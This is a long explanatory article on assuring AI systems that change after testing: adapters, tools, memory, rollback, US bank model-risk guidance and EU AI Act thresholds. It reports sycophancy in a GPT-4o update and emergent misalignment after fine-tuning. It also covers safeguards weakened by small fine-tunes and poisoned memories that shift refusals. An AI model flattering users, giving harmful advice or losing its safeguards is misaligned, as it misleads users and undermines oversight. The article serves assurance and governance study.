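# Assurance for AI systems that keep changing: updates, adapters, tools, memory and rollback

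## What does a per-model risk assessment assume, and which systems break the assumption?

AI assurance means establishing justified confidence, backed by evidence that others can check, that an AI system meets a stated claim about its safety or performance. A claim might be that a chatbot refuses to write malware, or that a scan-reading program misses at most one tumour in fifty. Testers gather the evidence, and an authorised person or body approves the system for use. Established procedures usually test and approve one model at a time. Many deployed systems, however, are collections of parts that different people change at different times, and it is often unclear how far earlier test results still apply after a change.

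A model here means a trained program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a saved, fixed set of weights. Users usually interact with a system, which combines a snapshot with written instructions, software tools, stored memory and filters that block certain inputs or outputs. A configuration is one exact combination of these parts.

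*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, operating within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its lifecycle. In this framework, an assurance claim is a statement in which the people concerned must have that confidence, and an assurance case is the structured argument, with its evidence, that the claim is true. The definition covers the whole lifecycle, and updates, learning and changed circumstances can all alter performance after deployment. The paper therefore concludes that a declaration of assurance must depend on continuing work to maintain it, including revalidation at intervals or after particular events.

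### The fixed-object assumption

A per-model framework is a risk process that tests, documents and approves each identified model separately. A model is usually trained, frozen, tested, approved and deployed, in that order. Freezing is the easiest of these steps to overlook, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Once the developer stops changing the weights, a government safety institute can test the model and write a report that describes what people will use, because the tested model and the deployed model are the same. The report stays valid until the developer releases another version, which the institute then tests.

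Suppose the tests support a claim C about the tested model, M. The approval needs C to hold for the deployed model, M′. The evidence carries over if M and M′ are identical, but otherwise someone has to show that the difference does not affect C. This may be easy. A new template for laying out letters probably doesn't affect a finding about arithmetic errors, but further training on customer conversations might well invalidate a finding about refusals. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will respond to actions, uses the term "assurance renewal" for determining whether a changed system can inherit an earlier safety claim.

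Banks met the same assumption earlier, in the statistical models they use for credit and pricing. Their model risk management practice dates back to SR 11-7, guidance that US supervisors issued in 2011, which requires independent validation, continuing monitoring and analysis of outcomes. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) identifies a largely unstated premise in this approach, that a validated model gives stable outputs between periodic reviews. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, describe the premise as a "stable identity", meaning that the weights, form of input and form of output stay the same until an explicit change event occurs. A credit scorecard fits that description well because its formula does not change until the bank replaces it.

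When the assumption fails, the test report is still accurate for the snapshot that the testers examined, but nobody can rely on it as a description of the system in service. The model card, in which a developer sets out a model's capabilities and limits, also describes an earlier version. After an accident, investigators have to work out whether the original training, a later change or a combination of the two was responsible.

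*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which presents an investment process built from AI agents, points out that nobody can exactly reproduce a recommendation once the provider has retired the model behind it. One remedy it lists is pinning, which means using one named model version for a whole review cycle. Pinning gives a per-model assessment fixed weights to assess during that cycle, but the system's instructions, tools and memory can still change.

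### An invented example: the insurer's claims assistant

An invented insurer uses an AI assistant to help staff settle claims. The insurer works from a base model, the general model from which adapted versions descend. It keeps three snapshots live: the current one, a trial version that a few staff use, and an older one for rollback (returning to an earlier version after a fault). It has also trained eight adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour and that engineers can attach or remove without retraining the base. One adapter handles motor claims, another flood damage, and so on. The assistant runs with one adapter or none, so there are nine adapter states. Five tools, including a policy database and a payment system, can each be on or off, which gives 2⁵ = 32 settings.

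3 snapshots × 9 adapter states × 32 tool settings = 864 configurations

The count excludes memory, which would increase it, and holds instructions and safeguards constant. It also assumes that every adapter works on every snapshot and that every combination of tools is allowed, though a real insurer would surely rule some combinations out.

Suppose the approval rests on tests of the current snapshot with no adapter and all five tools on. Those tests directly cover one of the 864 configurations. Fifteen others differ from it only in the snapshot (2), the adapter (8) or one tool (5). Replacing one snapshot with a new one retires 288 configurations and adds 288 that nobody has run, and adding a sixth tool doubles the total to 1,728. Even if testing them all were practical, an approval of "the model" would not specify which configurations it covers.

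An organisation's model population is all the related configurations that it runs or keeps ready. The phrase is descriptive and has no settled technical meaning. Narayanan and Nagaraj use "population of models" in an everyday sense for a traditional bank's separately owned models, while *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses "fleet" for many agents on a shared base model. The insurer's configurations are related, and a version's lineage is the record of which model, data and changes it descends from. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists lost deployment lineage among the ways a model update can weaken safety, and warns that merging several adapters may erase the assumptions under which testers evaluated each of them.

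### Kinds of change

Engineers often use one word for quite different changes. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) gives the example of a change-log entry for a medical system, which reports that developers fine-tuned the model on recent hospital data and incorporated new clinical guidelines. In the example, the developers trained an adapter on the hospital data while the base weights stayed frozen, and separately updated a library of guideline documents that the system consults as it answers. An auditor who reads only "fine-tuned" cannot tell whether the whole system needs revalidation.

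Their remedy is to give each of 48 techniques for altering a trained model a position on six dimensions:

- mechanism, or what changes
- goal
- data requirements
- persistence, or how long the change lasts
- scope, or how much of the model's structure it affects
- the type of model

Mechanism, persistence and scope are the dimensions that bear most directly on old test evidence, and the paper comments on rollback in its categories for persistence and scope. Who makes the change is not a dimension, although the paper suggests adding a label for the level of access in future. Switching a tool on or off has no row of its own. The paper deliberately leaves out output filters and human review because they do not modify the model's parameters, its context or the process of adapting it.

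The table adapts their scheme; the column for people and the row for tools are additions to it.

| Change | What changes | Who typically makes it | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining or full fine-tuning | All the weights | The developer, or a customer who holds the weights | Until the next version | Restore a complete earlier snapshot |
| Swappable adapter | Added weights; the base stays frozen | Developer or customer | Until someone removes it | Detach the adapter |
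| Merging models | A new set of weights with several parents | Whoever holds the parents' weights | Until the next version | Restore an earlier snapshot |
| Standing instructions, document library | What the model reads | The operator | Until the next edit | Restore the saved earlier text |
| A user's own prompt | What the model reads, once | The user | One request or session | It clears by itself |
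| Open-ended learning during use | The weights, by accumulation | The training process, from live data | No set end | Return to a saved snapshot, if one exists |
| Tool on or off | What the system can do | The operator | Until someone reverses it | Flip the switch back |

Afdideh and colleagues assigned positions in the taxonomy by judgement, after reviewing academic and industry literature. When they tested whether their nine families of techniques form distinct clusters, the score was near zero, as they had expected for groupings meant only for navigation. They offer the taxonomy as a vocabulary for describing a change before anyone assesses its legal consequences. A change's position in the taxonomy does not measure how much it alters behaviour, and a small adapter can matter more in use than a large retraining run.

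### Scheduled updates and learning during use

Developers usually update a model's weights on a schedule. They collect feedback, train a new version, test it and release it, and the weights then stay fixed while people use the model. In continual learning, the weights change during use, so there is no new version to prompt another round of testing. According to the January 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models, the most capable ones, and was still fairly far off.

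Some commercial practice already falls between the two. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says it turns users' interactions with its coding model, Composer, into a training signal and produces a new checkpoint every five hours. Each checkpoint is a fixed snapshot, so a tester could in principle examine every one. But that schedule produces about 34 checkpoints a week. If all of them went into service, the snapshot tested in a week-long safety evaluation would be more than thirty releases old by the time the results appeared.

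### Changed weights and changed surroundings

A system can also change while its weights stay the same. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the components around a typical model: tools that search stored documents and rank the results, a framework that directs the steps of a task, guardrail classifiers, and a cache. Each has its own provider and version, and a change to any of them changes how the whole system behaves. Stored context can change its behaviour too. *Context Scaling* (2026) describes how poisoned summaries and memories can carry errors from one session to the next, and how repeated updates to stored state can shift what a system refuses to do. Both can happen after the system's checkpoint has passed a safety evaluation.

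*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that much current policy assumes a model's capabilities depend primarily on the computing power and data used to train it. The paper collects cases in which other factors improved performance. On several well-known benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, which the paper rates as the stronger model overall, by using roughly one and a half to two and a half times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combines a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw.

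The paper, written mostly by Google DeepMind staff, selects these cases to support a position, and it concedes that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully extend what is possible. So a finding about a model may still hold after many changes to the system around it. But the approval still needs some reason to think that the particular change is harmless.

Repair also differs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts a harmful document, which an operator can delete, with a harmful pattern in the weights, which nobody knows how to remove reliably. But an operator who kept a good snapshot of the weights can restore it, and a poisoned memory may have spread into other memories before anyone deletes the original. *Context Scaling* calls for separate audit trails for rolling back weights and rolling back outside state. This makes sense for the insurer, because restoring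 its older snapshot alone would not restore the assistant's older memory.

Whether anyone reassesses a system often depends on who changes it. Narayanan and Nagaraj describe two ways a change can bypass a bank's change control. An outside provider may replace the weights behind a service on its own release schedule, so a model the bank validated yesterday could be running on different weights today with no record of the change at the bank. Someone inside the bank may also edit its assistant's instructions without logging the edit as a change to the model. Narayanan and Nagaraj base this argument on how such services work. Their simulation of 17 agents examines how failures spread and how to detect drift, and does not measure how often providers make unannounced changes. As a partial remedy, they propose that the bank's software periodically check which version is running through the provider's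 interface, which helps only if the provider reports versions accurately.

The per-model procedure is still useful. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* defends the traditional cycle of inventory, validation, monitoring and documented governance as the right framework for AI agents too, with an extra layer once many agents share a base model. Narayanan and Nagaraj write of the "structural obsolescence" of static inventories, but their own design keeps an inventory and a validation gate, and mostly changes how quickly the entries are updated and what triggers an update. Both would have the insurer list its assistant and test it. They would have more to disagree about when someone enables the payment tool, because the assistant can then send money even though its weights haven't changed.

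## How do existing rules decide whether a changed model needs a new assessment?

US bank supervisors mostly let the bank decide whether a changed model needs a new assessment. In the European Union, the answer depends partly on who changes the model. The original developer must keep one assessment current for as long as the model exists. Another company that alters the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses a very large amount of computing power. Neither regime sets a general numerical threshold for how much a model's behaviour must change before old test results are no longer valid.

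### US bank guidance, 2011 to 2026

The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, followed the financial crisis. According to an American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, banks before 2008 relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress, and nobody sufficiently independent challenged them. SR 11-7 led banks to list their models in an inventory and give each one a named owner, in addition to the independent validation and monitoring described earlier.

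On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced SR 11-7: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2 and, at the OCC, as Bulletin 2026-13. It defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This definition covers a scorecard that estimates a borrower's chance of default, but not spreadsheet arithmetic or software that follows fixed rules.

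A bank generally validates a model before first using it, although one with an urgent need may start earlier under tighter limits. After that, validation has no fixed interval. The agencies list the "frequency and scope of model changes" among the factors that affect when and how a bank validates, along with the model's purpose, its method and the limits of the data. If monitoring shows results outside the bank's own performance thresholds, the bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. A new use calls for extra analysis of that use. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to list and monitor it. These principles also apply to models bought from vendors, even when the vendor withholds the code or the training data.

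Under the guidance, a bank that refits its mortgage-default model on fresh data every month has reason to validate it more often than a scorecard that stays the same for five years. But the guidance doesn't set a number of refits, or a size of change in the estimates, that triggers a new validation, so two banks could treat the same refit differently and both comply.

The guidance also has little legal force. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that it contains no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In a footnote, they keep the power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. So a bank that never revalidated a heavily altered model would not be criticized for ignoring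 the guidance, but might still face action if the practice were unsafe or unsound.

### Generative and agentic AI in banks

Another footnote excludes generative AI, and agentic AI that carries out tasks with little supervision, from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI model. If a bank ran the invented insurer's claims assistant, the base model and all eight adapters would fall outside SR 26-2. The bank would have to use its general risk management and governance to determine the controls.

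*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* argues that periodic validation cannot work for systems that keep changing. In its hypothetical example, a hedge fund has used a trading signal for eighteen months. The signal retrains monthly, so it has changed about eighteen times since the fund validated it at launch. It also depends on an outside vendor's embedding model, which converts news text into numbers. If the vendor upgrades that model, the strategy's returns could shift without setting off an alert, because no single component is broken. The fund's trading limits would not reveal the problem either, because they restrict which trades the system may make, and the system can stay within them even if the way it chooses trades changes completely.

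The reasoning is good, but the evidence for how common the problem is seems weak. The paper reports that 88% of finance professionals had no operational governance framework for agentic AI, based on a LinkedIn poll with self-selected respondents. In regulatory filings, which are a more reliable source, 24 of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal governance policy. But the lack of a formal policy doesn't show that a firm's models have drifted.

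The argument also works best against a fixed validation schedule, which US bank guidance no longer depends on, if it ever did. Even before the guidance was replaced, the OCC had told community banks that it did not require annual validation. A bank whose model retrains monthly may validate it monthly, or whenever its outputs change by an amount the bank has chosen. The weakness is that no rule requires the bank to choose an amount.

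Supervisors reply that the excluded systems are still subject to ordinary risk governance. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May 2026 that she expected other risk-management and governance practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. In June, unnamed sources told Reuters that examiners had begun asking banks about vendors, human oversight and "kill switches" (published by CNA as *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). By October, examiners were also asking how banks limit, audit and shut down AI agents, according to Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The American Banker article accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed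 it without a replacement. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests these systems, and the bank has to work out for itself which tests would be adequate.

The OCC has since partly filled the gap. On 4 November 2026 it issued Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* counts sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. According to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC accepts the critics' main point that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient for a system whose behaviour changes through model updates, prompts or modifications by third parties.

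Examiners following this framework concentrate on consequences and autonomy. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports an example in which a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions might pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, switching on the claims assistant's payment tool deserves more attention than replacing an adapter that helps it write letters. But the framework imposes no new requirements on banks. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider, and expects to keep revising the text. The framework gives examiners better questions to ask, but banks still have no mandatory re-evaluation trigger, meaning a condition set in advance that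 requires them to renew their evidence.

More guidance may follow. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They do not appear to have done so by November 2026. The FDIC has published a separate request about its examinations of banks' information technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, that request mentions agentic AI and seeks views on how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from controlled experiments.

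### One model for life in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops such a model and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers generally have to document their models, unless they release them free of charge under an open-source licence with public weights. Models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models, don't qualify for this exemption, and their providers must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations computers perform.

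Applying these duties to a model that keeps changing requires deciding when it becomes a different model. The European Commission acknowledges in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that this is difficult, because developers compress models, merge them and train new ones on the outputs of old ones. It therefore defines a model very broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities, and everything the provider later does to it counts as part of the same model. Throughout that lifecycle, the provider must keep any documentation the Act requires up to date. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also assess that risk continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions.

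This approach prevents a provider from avoiding its duties by calling an update minor or treating the first assessment as final. But two versions that legally count as the same model can behave quite differently, so that legal status is no evidence that test results from the old version still apply to the new one.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

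### The one-third threshold

The guidelines treat downstream modifiers, companies that change a model supplied by another company, separately from the original provider. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

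A modifier may not know the original figure and may be unable to estimate it. In that case the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk (a third of 10²⁵)
- about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model (a third of 10²³, the level above which the Commission usually treats a model that generates language as general-purpose)

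Suppose the insurer's base model has 70 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. The insurer trains one adapter on 50 million tokens of old claims files.

Original training: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

One third of that: 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

One adapter: at most 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁷) = 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

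The adapter's training compute is a hundred thousand times too small to make the insurer a provider. If the insurer didn't know how much compute the developer used to train the base model, a fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP would apply, because the base model is below the systemic-risk threshold. This fallback is 63 times lower than one-third of the base model's actual training compute, but the combined compute for all eight adapters would still be about 200 times too small to reach it.

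A modifier that crosses the threshold must document only its modification, including the new training data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified model counts as carrying it too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risk. The guidelines leave some doubt about who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's own interface. Control over the weights may be an important factor, so the law could treat the resulting adapter as the original provider's work.

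### Does compute measure changed risk?

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and defends its use mainly on practical grounds. A company can estimate compute fairly easily, whereas thoroughly testing what a modified model can do might cost a small firm more than the modification did. The threshold is relative because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small model on the same data. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and describes the test as primarily forward-looking.

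Compute, though, is a poor measure of how much a model's risks have changed. A short fine-tune can weaken a model's safeguards with very little compute, a danger the EU's own Code of Practice addresses by calling for safeguards that withstand "fine-tuning attacks". A company could also use a third of the original compute to teach a model several more languages and leave most of its dangerous capabilities unchanged. Changes to tools, standing instructions and memory, such as switching on the insurer's payment tool, need no training compute.

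The compute total under the accounting rules can also fail to reflect the effect of that compute on the model. If the original model carries systemic risk, a modifier must count the compute it spends generating private training data, including data it later discards, but not compute spent on publicly accessible synthetic data. Two companies could therefore train the same model on the same text, end up with the same behaviour, and report different totals. In distillation, where a developer trains one model on another's outputs, the compute used to train the parent model does not count either.

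It is also unclear what happens when modifications accumulate. If three companies in succession each add 20% to the training compute of the model they receive, the last model has used about 73% more training compute than the first (1.2³ ≈ 1.73), but each company has stayed below the one-third threshold. The European Commission insists on judging cases individually and could decide that one of these companies had changed the model significantly. But in its published answers to common questions, it describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed one third, which gives less reason to expect such a decision.

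These objections matter less if the threshold is only meant to settle which company carries the duties. The Commission reasons that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk, so the modifier should take over. It seems to follow that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. This makes sense for a model with systemic risk, because its provider already has to assess that risk. But the insurer's base model falls below the 10²⁵ threshold. Unless the Commission designates it as a systemic risk anyway, these provisions do not require anyone to reassess its risks after the insurer attaches an adapter. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which allow a provider to specify some changes in advance, may still apply to the assistant as a whole.

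### When a Model Report needs updating

The most detailed rules on change are in the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out what companies that sign the code should do about systemic risk. Signing helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act but isn't conclusive proof. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The report must also name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

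A signatory has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The chapter gives five examples:

- one of the conditions named in the report has occurred
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for instance through further training, extra tools or more computing power during use
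- people are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one
- new findings suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, or testing methods have improved materially

This covers far more than the one-third threshold does. A new tool can be enough to trigger a re-evaluation, and so can a change in the outside world, even if the model stays the same. Under the first example, some of the triggers also come from each report itself, so a regulator can read them in advance.

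The deadline depends on the reason for the update.

| Situation | What the signatory must do |
|---|---|
| It deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, and will release the change | Finish the full risk assessment and the updated report before release |
| It learns of some other ground for an update | Update within a "reasonable" time |
| The model is among its most capable on the market | Send an updated report at least every six months |
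| It has confirmed an update | Give the AI Office access within five business days |

A company can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month. The AI Office may let a company acting in good faith deliver a report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay.

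A full assessment can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, but it can still be slow. Samwald and colleagues suggest that evaluation teams need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. At Cursor's pace, a developer would produce about 134 checkpoints in those four weeks. A signatory could release at that speed only if very few checkpoints materially undermined its justification and it could quickly identify those that did. The chapter provides for such checks through "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that the signatory sets in advance, based for example on time, training compute or access to tools.

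Much therefore depends on how the company applies the word "materially" to its own model, since the chapter does not define the word with a number. The AI Office can check the company's judgement by requesting information or evaluating the model.

The chapter also goes beyond the simplest per-model assessment, because "model" can cover many versions, including some with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. An assessment should consider all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, any of these with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. Testing these extremes takes much less work than testing every combination, and it works as long as the dangerous versions are among those chosen.

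### Models that inherit evidence

Another rule lets a company rely on an older model's record when assessing a new one. The older model, called a safe reference model, must normally have been through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have its report. The company also needs enough information about the older model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and no good reason to believe its risks are unacceptable. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular systemic risk if three conditions hold. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases. There must also be no known differences between the two models that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

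Suppose a provider has assessed a model that solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and then makes a smaller, cheaper version. If the new version solves 45%, it passes that benchmark for cyber risk. If it solves 70%, it fails unless the provider can show that the increase makes no material difference to the risk. When a model qualifies for a risk, its provider can skip testing by independent outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates.

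The rule spares evaluators from repeating expensive tests on weaker models, which seems sensible. But its benchmark condition is much better at detecting new capabilities than a loss of restraint. A version that had stopped refusing dangerous requests could score the same as its parent on hacking tasks. Only the condition about differences would catch this, and only if the company knew about the change. Companies must allow a margin for uncertainty, but the exemption also removes the outside evaluators who might have found a difference the company missed.

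A model that was on the market before the chapter appeared can serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment, as long as the company meets the other requirements. Its time in public use provides some evidence of safety, but that evidence was not gathered under the chapter's testing standards.

A reference model can also lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference for each model that relied on it, or to complete the work it had skipped. If a serious incident caused the loss of status, the company may have to act sooner, because an incident involving a similar model is one of the grounds for updating a Model Report.

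## How far can retraining, fine-tuning or an adapter move a model from what was tested?

An update that a provider considers minor can change a model's behaviour enough for users to notice within days. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive and effective. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

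OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company builds such an update. Developers fine-tune a trained model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. In this second step, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Developers often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them in one model.

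The April update combined several changes, including changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

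OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it, and most of the results were good:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users; none tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |

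The experts did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some worried more about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the model because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce subtle updates along with their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. OpenAI made these promises a week after the failure, so the post-mortem can't show whether they worked.

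OpenAI did test the new version, so a rule requiring a fresh assessment after every update would not have caught the problem by itself. The assessment would also have needed to include a test for sycophancy, or to treat the experts' vague unease as sufficient reason to stop the release.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Two years earlier, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) had measured large shifts between versions of models that are now obsolete. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, they asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half of the numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 638 characters to about four. The prompt told the model to think step by step, but the June version answered only yes or no.

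Many people took the results as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the study had measured behaviour rather than capability. A model can have an ability that a particular prompt does not elicit, and fine-tuning can bring out or suppress that ability. The first version of the study had also tested only prime numbers. The newsletter's test of 500 composite (non-prime) numbers showed that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", and that neither was really checking for factors.

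Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers, and the revised study still shows the fall to 51.1%. This is compatible with the newsletter's finding because the two tests used different composites. The newsletter excluded composites with any factor below 30, whereas the revised study drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about half of which are even. The March version could identify the easy composites. The June version answered "composite" almost every time, which gives about 50% accuracy on any set split evenly between primes and composites.

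The objection holds against the claim that GPT-4 lost an ability, but a business relying on the model might not care whether its abilities changed or only its behavior. If a company's software depends on a prompt that worked in March and fails in June, the software is broken, even if another prompt would still work. AI as Normal Technology makes this point itself. The distinction matters more when the claim is about whether a model is dangerous. If an updated model scores lower on a test of hacking skill, it may have lost the skill, or it may only have stopped displaying it in response to the test's prompts. In the second case, a different prompt or a little more fine-tuning could get the model to display it again.

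### How an adapter changes a model

Full fine-tuning can alter every weight in a model. The most common kind of adapter uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a compact correction to some of them. Much of a language model consists of matrices, which are large grids of numbers that transform one list of numbers into another. If W is one of these matrices, the adapted version is:

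W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Training adjusts only the two thin matrices B and A. The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a setting that controls how strongly the correction counts. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and an adapter of rank 8, the numbers to train are:

Full matrix: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216

Adapter: (4,096 × 8) + (8 × 4,096) = 65,536

The adapter has 1/256 (about 0.4%) as many numbers as the matrix it corrects, so it takes few resources to train and little space to store. Engineers can remove it by subtracting the same correction. Its low rank restricts the correction to at most eight independent directions but does not limit how far the matrix moves in those directions.

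Some software divides α by √r instead of r. With α = 64 and r = 32, dividing by √r multiplies the correction by about 11.3, while dividing by r multiplies it by 2. The same saved B and A would therefore have more than five times the effect with √r, so a record of an adapter's lineage has to include its settings as well as its weights.

An adapter's file size is also a poor guide to how much it changes a model. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) measured the total change that each of four public adapters made to Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of every number in the correction. A mathematics adapter of rank 8 had a norm of 16.6, while a general language adapter of rank 32 had a norm of 1.1, although its file was four times as large.

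The norm of an adapter's correction isn't a good guide to behaviour either. Without an adapter, the model solved 70.7% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The mathematics adapter lowered this to 66.0%, and the language adapter, whose correction was about fifteen times smaller, lowered it to 65.4%. A medical adapter with a slightly larger correction than the language adapter left the score about the same.

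### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour well outside that task. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, including suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Matched control models did not show this effect, which is called emergent misalignment. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the model, such as deceiving them or encouraging harm.

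Later researchers produced the effect with incorrect advice in many subjects and with several families of models. They mostly measured it as Betley and colleagues had, by asking a few open questions and having another model judge the answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They trained adapters for eight models with public weights on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, for 104 combinations in total.

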